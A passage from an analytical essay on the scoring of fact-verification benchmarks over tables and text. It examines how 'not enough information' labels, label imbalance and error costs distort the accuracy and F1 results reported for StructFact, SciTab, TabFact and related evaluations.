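On this scale they are equal. The correction accounts for lucky guesses but not for the difficulty of the neutral claims, which GPT-3 was not given. If the 600 neutral claims were restored and its verdicts on the other 1,200 stayed the same, its accuracy could be anywhere from 57 to 90 per cent. It could be even lower, because a model that is allowed to answer "neutral" will sometimes do so when it shouldn't.

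A score of this kind is comparable with other results on the same 1,200 claims when the same two answers are allowed. TabFact scores have the same 50 per cent chance level, but they come from different tables and claims. The two-way SEM-TAB-FACTS score isn't equivalent either, because systems could still lose points by answering "unknown".

Different ways of turning three labels into a two-way score can give completely different results. The next table shows how the average SEM-TAB-FACTS system and the later version of Acharya's system score under four scoring rules.

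| Scoring rule | Average system | Acharya's later version |
|---|---|---|
| All three labels | 66.3% | 49.5% |
| Drop unknown claims, count "unknown" answers as errors | 74.7% | 40.2% |
| Drop unknown claims, ignore "unknown" answers | 75.4% | 81.7% |
| Merge refuted and unknown into "not supported" | 69.2% | 69.1% |

Acharya's system is far behind under the official two-way rule, ahead if only its actual verdicts count, and level if refuted and unknown are merged into one label. The answers are the same in every row. Its "unknown" answers to refuted claims are errors under the official rules but correct once the labels are merged. A paper that reports "two-way accuracy" on a three-way dataset therefore needs to specify which rule it used.

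Researchers who test a three-way model on TabFact also have to decide how to score its NEI answers. *TabVer* trains its models on FEVEROUS and runs them on TabFact without further training. It describes TabFact's second label as "Not Supported", covering both refuted and NEI claims. This matches the dataset's formal definition, but the dataset's filtering removed undecidable claims. A model that answers NEI on a refuted claim gets credit if the evaluation counts NEI as "not supported", but no credit if it counts NEI as an error.

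### When errors have different costs

Accuracy counts every error equally, whether a system labels a claim "supported" when the evidence doesn't settle it or answers "unknown" when the table contains the answer. These errors affect users very differently, because someone who reads "unknown" can look elsewhere, but someone who reads "supported" will probably stop looking.

The two SEM-TAB-FACTS systems in the last table make very different errors:

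| Error | Average system | Acharya's later version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the verdict on a settled claim | 127 | 47 |
| Gives a verdict on an unsettled claim | 88 | 18 |
| Answers "unknown" to a settled claim | 5 | 265 |
| All errors | 220 | 330 |

Suppose that a journal uses one of these systems to check sentences against its tables, and an editor looks into every "unknown". Let a needless "unknown" cost 1 unit of the editor's time and a wrong verdict cost $c$ units, because someone has to find and correct it later. A correct "unknown" adds no cost, since that sentence needs another source in any case. The total costs are

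$$\text{average system: } 5 + 215c \qquad\qquad \text{Acharya: } 265 + 65c$$

Accuracy corresponds to $c = 1$, where the average system is clearly better. The two systems are equal when $c$ is about 1.7. A third option is to use no system and treat every sentence as unknown, which gives a penalty of 522 units, one for each settled claim.

| Cost of a wrong verdict | Average system | Acharya's later version | Always "unknown" |
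|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **220** | 330 | 522 |
| 3 | 650 | **460** | 522 |
| 5 | 1,080 | 590 | **522** |

If a wrong verdict is three times as bad as a needless "unknown", the system that is 49 per cent accurate is a better choice than the one at 66 per cent. If it is five times as bad, the journal would do better to use neither system and have the editor check everything.

Some wrong verdicts can also do more harm than others. A false "supported" lets an incorrect sentence be published, while a false "refuted" may only make the author recheck the table. Suppose that these errors carry penalties of 5 and 2 units, and a needless "unknown" still carries a penalty of 1. The average system wrongly answers "supported" 153 times and "refuted" 62 times, for a total penalty of 894. Acharya's system makes these errors 11 and 54 times, for a total of 428, which is now lower than the total for checking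 everything by hand. The average system's "supported" verdicts are right only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for Acharya's.

If a model gives a probability for each label, a developer can adapt it to new penalties for errors by changing the point at which it answers "not enough information" (NEI), without needing a new model. Suppose any wrong verdict has a penalty of $c$ and a wrong NEI answer has a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is then $c(1 - p_S)$ for answering "supported" and $1 - p_N$ for answering NEI, where $p_S$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of supported and NEI. For example, a model might give the claim "Harbour is longer than North" probabilities of 60 per cent for supported, 10 per cent for refuted and 30 per cent for NEI. At $c = 1$ the expected penalties are 0.4 and 0.7, so the model should answer "supported". At $c = 3$ they are 1.2 and 0.7, so it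 should answer NEI. This works only if the probabilities are realistic, so that claims given a 60 per cent probability of being supported turn out to be supported about 60 per cent of the time.

Müller and colleagues raised their system's threshold for answering "neutral" to improve its accuracy. They had trained the neutral detector on equal numbers of neutral and other claims, but only 17 per cent of the development set was neutral, so they required a score above 4 instead of above 0. If the score is read as log-odds, the detector had to give a claim about a 98 per cent probability of being neutral. This threshold will have contributed to the system's low recall on neutral claims, which is therefore partly a result of optimising for accuracy. With a lower threshold, the system would have found more of the neutral claims but also answered "neutral" to more claims that the table could settle.

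Zhou and colleagues instead changed the training. In three of the eight models that detected unknown claims, they weighted errors on unknown claims 1.5 times as heavily as other errors, to balance precision and recall. They didn't base this ratio on how much a mistake would harm a user, and the competition didn't provide that information.

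## Fact, non-fact and not enough information in StructFact

Huang and colleagues built StructFact in August 2024 from four older datasets with different tasks and labels. The scores are hard to interpret because the label "not enough information" (NEI) is rare and the other labels follow several sets of rules. A system that always answers "Yes" is about as accurate as the best models in the original tests.

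### Four datasets under one scheme

Each StructFact question comes with tables, lists, sentences or a mixture of these as evidence. The answers "Yes", "No" and "Not Sure Enough" correspond to supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI).

| Source | Original content | Labels it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | claims to check against Wikipedia | supported, refuted, NEI |
| TabFact | claims to check against a table | supported, refuted |
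| ToTTo | sentences describing a table | supported |
| SQA | questions about a table, with answers | supported |

Annotators rewrote all of this material as yes-or-no questions. For example, SQA has a question about which country received no gold medals at the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, with the answer "Colombia". For StructFact, they changed it to whether Colombia is one of the countries that won no gold medals there.

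StructFact contains 5,199 supported questions (62.3 per cent), 2,881 refuted (34.5 per cent) and 260 labelled not enough information (3.1 per cent). Huang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the use of real-world data, but it also follows from their choice of sources, since they drew only true items from ToTTo and SQA.

StructFact does not state where its NEI questions came from. FEVEROUS is the obvious candidate, because a comparison of datasets in the appendix shows it as the only one of the four sources with an NEI label. The structured-data part of *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?*, an earlier benchmark with one author in common, also has 250 NEI claims, all from FEVEROUS, and StructFact may have reused most of them. A few questions could still have become NEI when the annotators rewrote them.

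### What the labels mean after mixing

A "Yes" can mean that a TabFact worker judged a claim true of its table, that somebody wrote the sentence to describe a table, or that the table contains the answer to a question. A "No" from TabFact means that the table contradicts the claim, whereas a "No" from FEVEROUS can also mean that a reader of the evidence would feel misled. If the NEI questions come from FEVEROUS, the label means that an annotator searched Wikipedia and didn't find enough evidence. The standard prompt gives the model the data, the question and the three possible answers, but doesn't explain these meanings.

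The NEI labels probably stay correct most often when carried over to StructFact. If all of Wikipedia doesn't settle a claim, a few cells and sentences from it won't either. But a supported label becomes wrong if any necessary evidence is missing.

One of the published examples seems to have this problem. The question is whether the tree *Sorbus hupehensis* has two varieties, one with narrow leaflets and one with broad, "even though" its leaves are green above and paler beneath. The evidence describes both varieties but not the colour of the leaves. FEVEROUS requires evidence for every part of a supported claim, so the right label would be NEI, but the gold label is "Yes". A GPT-4 model also answered "Yes", on the grounds that the colour was irrelevant. The experiments limited the evidence to 2,500 tokens, and if longer tables were cut off to fit, other questions may have lost their support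 too.

Huang and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.94 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. The annotators sorted the questions into five reasoning tasks, such as arithmetic, and the kappas appear to measure agreement on those tasks, so they are little help in judging the supported, refuted and NEI labels. One author also checked ten random questions from each task, a sample that would be expected to contain only one or two NEI questions.

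### The "Yes" baseline

A system that always answers "Yes" is right on 5,199 of the 8,340 questions, an accuracy of 62.3 per cent. Its precision on supported questions is 0.623 and its recall is 1, so its F1 on them is 0.768. Its F1 on the other two labels is zero, which gives

$$\text{weighted F1} = 0.623 \times 0.768 = 0.479 \qquad\qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{0.768 + 0 + 0}{3} = 0.256$$

GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023–24, got 62.50 per cent accuracy and a weighted F1 of 64.58 out of 100. It answered only about 13 more questions correctly than the baseline. Its weighted F1 is much higher than the baseline's because it recognised many refuted questions, on which the baseline scores zero.

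Huang and colleagues call their main measure "weighted accuracy", with weights that follow the frequency of the labels. This is the same as ordinary accuracy, which equals the average of each label's recall weighted by label frequency. The published figures confirm this reading, since the weighted recall in the appendix equals the accuracy in the main results in 37 of 40 cases (ten models, each under four prompts).

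GPT-4-turbo's best result is one of the three exceptions, because the appendix gives 60.67 instead of 62.50. The lower figure probably comes from a single run, since the appendix's scores for the five tasks add up to exactly 5,060 right answers. The main results are averages over three runs with the answer options in different orders. By the lower figure, GPT-4-turbo got 139 fewer questions right than the baseline.

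Only three of the 40 results in the main table are more accurate than always answering "Yes". Two of the three belong to LLaMA-3-8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, whose best score was 63.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues compare the weakest models with random guessing, which is much easier to beat because it is right only 33 per cent of the time.

To reduce the effect of the label imbalance, the appendix also gives macro-F1 and balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls on the three labels. The table compares the baseline with five of the models, using the prompt without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

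| System | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 62.3 | 47.9 | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 62.5 | 64.6 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 63.7 | 47.0 | 44.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B Instruct | 62.9 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 50.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 47.9 | 53.8 | 43.5 | 27.3 |

Balanced accuracy clearly separates GPT-4-turbo from the baseline. Qwen also scores higher than LLaMA on this metric, although LLaMA is 15 points ahead on accuracy.

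Some of the macro-F1 scores can't be correct averages over three labels. Qwen's score of 27.3 would mean that its three F1 scores add up to 81.9. No label has more than 62.3 per cent of the weight in weighted F1, so Qwen's weighted F1 could be at most 51.0, but the reported figure is 53.8. Mistral's scores have the same problem. The calculation probably treated invalid answers as a fourth label with an F1 of zero. If so, the macro-F1 of Qwen and Mistral should be about 36. The two GPT models' scores don't have this problem, so the reported macro-F1 scores exaggerate their lead over the smaller models.

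### The difficulty of the five tasks

The mix of labels also affects which questions look difficult. Huang and colleagues conclude that models are worst at "spatiotemporal cognition", meaning questions about dates and places, and next worst at arithmetic. They blame the mixture of data types in the tables. But the tasks have very different majority baselines:

| Task | Majority baseline | GPT-4-turbo, accuracy | GPT-4-turbo, balanced accuracy |
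|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 65.9 | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| Dates and places | 50.3 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| Several pieces of evidence | 77.3 | 58.4 | 47.2 |
| Irregular or incomplete tables | 58.2 | 68.9 | 58.3 |
| Tables combined with text | 75.7 | 64.6 | 49.4 |

The dates and places task is the only one with more refuted questions than supported ones. GPT-4-turbo beats the majority baseline by nearly 13 points on this task but falls 19 points below it on questions that need several pieces of evidence. Averaged over all ten models, dates and places rank last on accuracy but third on balanced accuracy. Arithmetic ranks last on balanced accuracy, so the part of the conclusion about arithmetic is better supported.

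The score of 58.3 on irregular tables is unreliable because that task has only three NEI questions. Getting one more of them right would raise balanced accuracy by 11 points.

### The 2025 version

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StructFact*, expanded the benchmark to 13,407 questions. They added knowledge-graph triples from FactKG and from TGQA, a dataset about reasoning over time, and had students write new questions about Wikipedia pages. The labels are now 6,643 supported, 6,411 refuted and 353 NEI. (The printed total for refuted questions is 5,411, but the figures for the five tasks add up to 6,411.)

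On the second version, always answering "Yes" gives an accuracy of only 49.5 per cent and a weighted F1 of 32.8. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 60.8 per cent on the first version, 1.5 points below that version's always-"Yes" baseline, and 65.1 per cent on the second, 15.6 points above the new baseline. The second version is a much better test of whether a model can separate supported questions from refuted ones, though NEI is even rarer, at 2.6 per cent.

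FactKG, one of the new sources, labels some claims refuted only because a triple is missing. StructFact adds "not enough information" as a third answer, but a model that chose it for such a claim would be marked wrong if the question kept FactKG's label.

FactKG has no NEI label, so the additional NEI questions probably include some that the students wrote. In one example from the paper, the question is whether Kamala Harris is Joe Biden's running mate in 2024. The table has "N/A" where the answer should be, and the gold label is "Not Sure Enough". This is a hard NEI question, like "Harbour is longer than North".

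These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest of the ten models came out in July 2024. Another benchmark, *ClaimDB*, tested 30 newer models in January 2026, and none got more than 83 per cent of the claims right. Its claims concern large databases, so the scores aren't comparable.

### How often models answer "not sure"

Both versions of StructFact show that, averaged over the ten models, the share of NEI answers is generally higher than the share of NEI gold labels. Huang and colleagues describe this as caution and compare it with human behaviour. Their confusion matrix for GPT-4o-mini on the 2025 version allows a closer look:

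| Gold label | Model: Yes | Model: No | Model: Not Sure Enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3,954 | 1,904 | 785 | 6,643 |
| Refuted | 1,261 | 4,706 | 444 | 6,411 |
| NEI | 126 | 156 | 71 | 353 |
| Total | 5,341 | 6,766 | 1,300 | 13,407 |

The model answered "Not Sure Enough" to 9.7 per cent of the questions, nearly four times the correct share, but it found only 71 of the 353 NEI questions. Its recall on NEI was 20 per cent and its precision 5.5 per cent. Its F1 was 0.66 on supported questions, 0.71 on refuted ones and 0.09 on NEI. The weighted F1 of 67.1 barely reflects the NEI score, which contributes only 0.2 of a point.

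Caution only partly explains this pattern. GPT-4o-mini gave a definite answer to 80 per cent of NEI questions, where caution is most warranted because the evidence can't settle them. It answered "not sure" about twice as often on NEI questions as on the others, so that answer is a weak sign that the evidence is insufficient.

Three published examples show different reasons for needless "not sure" answers. In one, the question is whether the Khotan Mosque dates from 1870 and is in Khotan, Xinjiang. The evidence gives the year but lists the location only as China. A GPT-4 model answered "not sure", with the explanation that the mosque's name suggests Khotan but the data doesn't confirm it. The gold label is "Yes", which is right if the name counts as evidence and the reader knows that Khotan is in Xinjiang, but the model's answer is reasonable on a strict reading of the table.

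In the second example, the question is whether the magazine Stylus gave an album an A, and the table shows a B. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model that had not been tuned to follow instructions, answered that there was too little information. This is wrong because the B rules out an A. In the third, LLaMA-3-8B was asked to check a Polish company's number of employees, which was in the table. Its answer turned to attendance at football games instead and ended with "not sure". All three answers count as the same kind of error.

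Asking models to explain their reasoning before they answer seems to make them choose NEI more often. With this prompt, LLaMA-3-8B Instruct's accuracy on the 2024 version fell from 62.9 to 43.0 per cent, but its balanced accuracy stayed at about 39.5. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell by nine points, and its balanced accuracy also stayed the same. Recall on NEI makes up a third of balanced accuracy but only 3 per cent of ordinary accuracy, so both models probably gained correct answers on NEI questions and lost many more on the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning hurts models of this kind. It does lower their accuracy, but this may be partly because a model that spells out its reasoning also identifies what the table doesn't state, as in the Khotan example.

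### Confidence in the answers

Huang and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the first token of its answer. GPT-4o-mini was more confident when it answered "Yes" than when it answered "No", and its confidence in both answers dropped noticeably when they were wrong. Its confidence in "not sure" answers was low whether they were right or wrong.

A developer could therefore use these probabilities to flag doubtful "Yes" and "No" answers for checking, but not to separate the few correct NEI answers from the many unnecessary ones. Even the "low" probabilities may be high in absolute terms, because the confidence chart in the 2025 version runs only from 0.80 to 1.00. If the chart covers most of the answers, the model typically gave its NEI answers a probability above 80 per cent, although only about one in eighteen of them was correct.

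### Questions without the table

Huang and colleagues also tested models without any evidence, keeping the original gold labels, to see whether the models could recall the facts from training. On the 2024 version, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60.8 to about 47 per cent. The drop was largest on arithmetic, from 62.5 to 25.8 per cent.

A label depends on both the question and its evidence. Without the table, every question becomes "not enough information" (NEI), but StructFact counts "not sure" as wrong for all except the few questions originally labelled NEI.

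Huang and colleagues reply that all the facts in StructFact come from Wikipedia, which language models are trained on, so a good model should be able to recall them. The prompt is consistent with that aim, since it instructs the model to use its knowledge, in effect replacing the table with the model's memory. This makes the test a legitimate measure of recall, but "not sure" now means that the model can't recall the answer, which the gold label cannot reflect.

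The argument holds for a question like the one about the Khotan Mosque, which names its subject and has a fixed answer. It fails for the example Huang and colleagues use to illustrate the prompt, which asks whether "the White Blood Cell (WBC) counts" are within the normal range. With the table, the answer is "No", because the count is 15,000 and the normal range is 4,000 to 11,000. Without it, nobody can know whose blood the question is about, so "Not sure" is the only sensible answer. The version of the prompt that asks for reasoning explicitly tells models to answer "Not sure" when they can't determine the answer. Some questions from TabFact may have the same problem, because their writers could assume that the reader could see the table.

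The 2025 version includes a second confusion matrix for GPT-4o-mini, without evidence, which makes it possible to see what kind of errors the model made:

| Outcome | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right "Yes" or "No" | 8,660 | 6,115 |
| Wrong "Yes" or "No" to a supported or refuted question | 3,165 | 3,092 |
| "Not sure" to a supported or refuted question | 1,229 | 3,847 |
| "Yes" or "No" to an NEI question | 282 | 196 |
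| Right "not sure" | 71 | 157 |

Without the evidence, accuracy falls from 65.1 to 46.8 per cent, but the model gives slightly fewer wrong "Yes" and "No" answers. The whole increase in errors comes from "not sure" answers to questions that the evidence would have settled. When the model does answer "Yes" or "No" to one of these questions, it is right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when it has the evidence.

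Huang and colleagues infer that language models lack adequate knowledge of the facts in structured data. The results suggest that GPT-4o-mini lacked knowledge of many of these facts, but they also show that it often abstained when it could have guessed. The accuracy score gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would keep the evidence about the model's memory without penalising it for abstaining instead of guessing.

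The NEI questions are even harder to interpret in this condition. Harris was Biden's running mate until he withdrew in July 2024, so a model with knowledge of the campaign might answer "Yes" to the question about her. That answer would count as wrong because of an "N/A" in a table the model was not given. A test of memory would be better without these questions.

GPT-4o-mini identified NEI questions almost as well without the evidence as with it. Without the evidence, its recall on these questions rose from 20 to 44 per cent, and its F1 fell only from 0.09 to 0.07. It was still about one and a half times as likely to answer "not sure" to an NEI question as to any other. Since it had no table to consult, something about the wording or obscurity of these questions must have helped.

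Two other experiments change the test conditions but keep the gold labels valid. In the first, Huang and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the tables and the items in the lists, which generally leaves the facts unchanged. On the 2024 version, this lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 4 to 8 points, depending on the task. When the evidence was removed, a sound answer could be marked wrong because the question had changed, but that can't explain the losses from shuffling.

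The second, StructFact-Unseen, uses data from new Wikipedia pages collected between 15 December 2024 and 14 January 2025, after GPT-4o-mini's training data ends. The model gets the evidence but can't have memorised it. Its scores were modestly lower than on older data, with a larger drop on questions that need several pieces of evidence. Huang and colleagues plan to update this set regularly, which will be necessary to keep it unseen by newer models.

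## When language models answer not enough information

On StructFact, GPT-4o-mini answered "not sure" almost four times as often as it should have, and it was seldom right when it did. A prompted model may answer "not enough information" (NEI) because it found a gap in the evidence, because the claim is hard, because the prompt sets a strict standard of proof, or because a program around the model overrode its verdict. These answers look the same in a table of results. Some recent experiments help distinguish some of these causes by changing the prompt, the model or the evidence while holding the rest fixed.

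### SciTab in 2023

*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested prompted models on 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers, of which 37 per cent are supported, 34 refuted and 29 NEI. The supported claims are sentences from the papers, and annotators kept only those that the table supports on its own. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote the refuted claims by reversing the supported ones with as few changes as possible. It also wrote candidate NEI claims when asked for claims relevant to a table, and annotators kept those that the table neither supports nor refutes.

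Lu and colleagues also examined why the table couldn't settle a sample of the NEI claims:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Too little matching evidence in the table | 33.3% |
| Needs expert knowledge of the field | 25.0% |
| Needs information from elsewhere in the paper | 15.0% |
| Refers to another table | 11.7% |
| Contains a vague pronoun, such as "it" | 8.3% |
| Leaves out specific information | 6.7% |

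For claims in the second row, the label depends on what the reader knows. A model that knows the field could reasonably give a verdict on some of them. Other claims in SciTab can be supported or refuted only with knowledge of the field, since about one in twenty of the reasoning steps that Lu and colleagues identified uses it.

They scored the models with macro-F1, once without the NEI claims and once with all three labels. The last two columns rescale each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. These results are for prompts without worked examples.

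| System | Two-way | Three-way | Two-way, rescaled | Three-way, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 63.6 | 32.5 | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| InstructGPT | 68.4 | 41.4 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 64.8 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Human | 92.4 | 84.7 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Adding the "not enough information" label lowered GPT-4's score about as much as the human annotator's, while InstructGPT's lead over guessing shrank by two thirds. The human scores are rough because they come from one person, who labelled 40 claims for the first test and 60 for the second.

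The confusion matrices for the two OpenAI models show that InstructGPT often answered NEI to supported and refuted claims, while GPT-4 often labelled NEI claims as supported or refuted. Lu and colleagues describe InstructGPT as less confident and GPT-4 as overconfident. They also found that the supported and refuted claims that drew an NEI answer typically needed long chains of reasoning. The table contained the answer to these claims, but the model couldn't work it out.

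The wording of the question may have encouraged this. The template for the open models asked whether the claim was true "based on the information in the table" and offered "True", "False" and "Unknown". A model that fails to complete a calculation could reasonably answer "Unknown", although the gold label depends only on what the table contains.

### Tuning the prompt

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) shows how automatic prompt rewriting affects NEI answers. Every prompt began with the same instruction, "Verify the given claim against the provided table data." An optimiser then had a language model propose new versions and kept the ones that scored best on 100 training examples, using accuracy as the only measure. Forty of the examples came from SciTab, 40 from PubHealthTab (a three-way dataset of public health claims) and 20 from TabFact.

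The experiments compared three optimisers, COPRO, MiPROv2 and SIMBA. SIMBA finds examples where the model's answers vary, has the model compare its successes with its failures, and adds the lessons to the instruction as rules. The models could answer directly, reason step by step, query the table with SQL or write Python. The experiments used MMSci, a set of 1,038 claims about scientific tables, only for testing. The table shows some results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. All figures except those in the last column are accuracies.

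| Method | Instruction | PubHealthTab | SciTab | TabFact | MMSci | MMSci, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | original | 88.3 | 66.4 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 61.6 |
| Step by step | MiPROv2 | 87.2 | 68.8 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 |
| SQL | original | 87.8 | 61.5 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| SQL | SIMBA | 90.6 | 66.2 | 86.1 | 85.9 | 65.0 |
| Python | original | 85.6 | 58.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 66.1 |
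| Python | SIMBA | 85.6 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 62.6 |

SciTab remained the hardest of the four datasets. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, achieved the best result on it, 70.6 per cent, by reasoning step by step. Some of the remaining errors may come from the dataset itself. Of 20 wrong answers from the Python method on SciTab, 14 involved problems in the data, such as vague claims, missing information or incorrect gold labels.

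Some of the tuned instructions cover when to answer NEI. SIMBA's version for direct answers includes the rule "Avoid returning 'not enough info' when the table provides sufficient data". This is reasonable, but it doesn't help the model decide whether the data are sufficient, so it can only make the model more willing to give a verdict. The version for step-by-step reasoning tells the model to compare the values in the table and to avoid assuming that a metric is missing "unless explicitly stated". Tables hardly ever include a note of what is missing, so a model that followed this literally would almost never answer NEI.

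The effect is clear on TabFact because it has no NEI claims, so every NEI answer is an error. The counts below come from the published confusion matrices for Qwen3-32B.

| Answers on TabFact | Direct, original | Direct, SIMBA | Step by step, original | Step by step, SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5,518 | 5,821 | 7,271 | 7,339 |
| Wrong verdict | 2,741 | 2,512 | 912 | 902 |
| NEI | 350 | 276 | 426 | 368 |

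With step-by-step reasoning, SIMBA's instruction produced 68 more right answers, 58 fewer NEI answers and only 10 fewer wrong verdicts. The paper credits the gain to better comparison of numbers, but most of it corresponds to the drop in NEI answers. With the direct method, by contrast, the model mainly switched from "supported" to "refuted", and the drop in NEI answers accounts for only a quarter of the gain.

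On a three-way dataset, the same push towards a verdict can also remove correct NEI answers. Not every tuned rule pushes that way. For the SQL method, SIMBA added a rule that if a table reports only a related metric, the model should conclude that the data do "not directly support the claim". This discourages a hasty "supported" but doesn't specify whether the answer should be "refuted" or NEI.

COPRO went further and renamed the labels. Its instruction for the SQL method tells the model to answer "supported, not supported, or insufficient evidence". These labels overlap, because a claim with insufficient evidence is also not supported. Accuracy on TabFact fell from 86.4 to 81.5 per cent with this instruction. The new names may not have caused the drop, because the instruction also made the model use SQL more often, and on SciTab far more of its queries failed.

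A model can answer NEI because its query failed, whether or not the table has enough information. In a sample of 50 SciTab claims, the smaller Qwen3-8B got five right when it reasoned step by step but wrong when it used SQL. In all five cases, the SQL query didn't run, and the model then stopped and answered "refuted" or NEI.

### High accuracy and low macro-F1 on MMSci

With the original instruction and SQL, Qwen3-32B was 87.5 per cent accurate on MMSci but had a macro-F1 of only 62.6. If the three labels were equally common, an accuracy of 87.5 per cent would put macro-F1 at about 87 or higher. At least one label must therefore be rare, and the model must do badly on it. Suppose that F1 was 0.90 on each of the other two labels. The F1 on the rare label would then be

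$$3 \times 0.626 - 2 \times 0.90 \approx 0.08$$

The rare label is probably "not enough information" (NEI), as in FEVEROUS and StructFact. The model may therefore be nearly useless at recognising NEI, even though it labels seven in eight of the test's claims correctly. On SciTab, where the labels are fairly balanced, accuracy and macro-F1 are almost the same.

The Python method had the same accuracy on MMSci, 87.5 per cent, but a macro-F1 of 66.1. If one label accounts for the whole difference, its F1 is about ten points higher. SIMBA then lowered the Python method's macro-F1 to 62.6 and raised the SQL method's to 65.0, while accuracy fell slightly for both. An optimiser that selects for accuracy can thus make a model better or worse at the rare label as a side effect.

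### Whether the model or a rule chose NEI

Two studies from November 2026, by the same team, look more closely at NEI answers. They use text as evidence, but the problems they describe could arise in any system that checks claims against a source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examines a system in which a search returns up to 40 passages, a selection step keeps at most eight, and a language model judge gives a verdict based on those. Rules then check whether the judge's citations and its assessments of the passages justify the verdict. If they don't, the system changes the answer to NEI.

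The researchers saved the result of every stage for 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. They began with small collections that contained little except the annotated evidence, so that the search would almost always find it. With Qwen 3.5 9B as judge, the system still labeled 34 claims NEI when their gold label was supported or refuted. The judge had received the complete annotated evidence for 33 of them. It returned NEI for 15 of these, and the rules changed its verdict to NEI for the other 18.

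One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the sentence that contradicts this. The judge marked the sentence as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its reasoning, but then gave the verdict "supported". Because there was no supporting passage to go with that verdict, a rule changed it to NEI. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the evidence was inadequate.

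Another rule triggered an extra check whenever a claim seemed to report what somebody had said. It was triggered by a claim that 35 per cent of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb. The check changed ten verdicts to NEI, and seven of those verdicts had been right. On AVeriTeC, the rules as a whole lowered the number of correct answers from 71 to 65 in 100. They did no overall harm on the Wikipedia claims, and they protect users from verdicts that the system can't trace to a passage.

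The judge's own 15 NEI answers mostly reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used. For example, it did not infer from a film's description as science fiction that the film wasn't horror. In four cases it identified a claim as coming from a satirical or fabricated news site but did not count this as refutation. In four others it omitted a step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. The strictness is defensible in the film example, since a film can belong to both genres, but dividing two given numbers needs no further evidence.

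Other models behaved similarly. The researchers gave ten judges the same claims and passages, and 215 of the claims were supported or refuted. The number of these that ended up labeled NEI ranged from 17 for Qwen 3.5 9B to 82 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The rules accounted for only 85 of the 476 cases across all ten judges. Nobody checked whether the passages contained the complete evidence, so some of the NEI answers may have been justified.

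### Larger models that answer NEI more often

The companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), removed the search. It gave every judge the same passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixing the annotated evidence with passages written for other claims. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 NEI and 45 with conflicting evidence. The last column of the table counts wrong answers other than NEI.

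| Judge | Right answers | NEI answers | Correct NEI answers | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 93 | 33 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 151 | 38 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 139 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 218 | 42 | 22 |

The smallest model, the 9B, got the most claims right. The 27B model gave 58 more NEI answers than the 9B model, including only five more correct ones, but it gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts. If a needless NEI answer has a penalty of 1 and a wrong verdict has a penalty of $c$, the total penalty is $60 + 50c$ for the 9B model and $113 + 28c$ for the 27B model. The 27B model is the better choice if a wrong verdict is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless NEI answer.

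In one claim, a court had sentenced two named men to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model answered "supported", which is the gold label, and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B model answered "not enough information" because no passage linked those names to the event.

The larger model lost points because it followed its prompt closely, while AVeriTeC's annotators were more lenient. The prompt allows "supported" only if the passages establish "the WHOLE claim", and requires NEI when evidence is missing or partial. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model and didn't try one tuned for the larger models. They also ran every model in a compressed form with its reasoning mode switched off. The results therefore don't show that larger models are generally more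 likely to answer NEI.

They also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim and a third judges what each quotation establishes. A program then derives the verdict, or abstains if no quotation passes its rules. One claim was that tourism makes up 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, and three passages put the share at 10, 10.9 and 8.2 per cent. The 9B, 27B and Gemma judges all refuted the claim. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained, because a rule requires the claim itself to state the period of any numerical comparison. Pavlíček and colleagues count such an abstention as an NEI answer, although the rule can cause an abstention without any model having found the evidence insufficient.

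### What models do when the evidence is missing

Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test without the annotated evidence, leaving only passages written for other claims. In the prompt, they instructed the judge to use only the passages and "not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge". A judge that followed these instructions should have answered NEI almost every time.

| Judge | Verdicts given, of 300 | Same as the gold label | Same as its verdict with the evidence |
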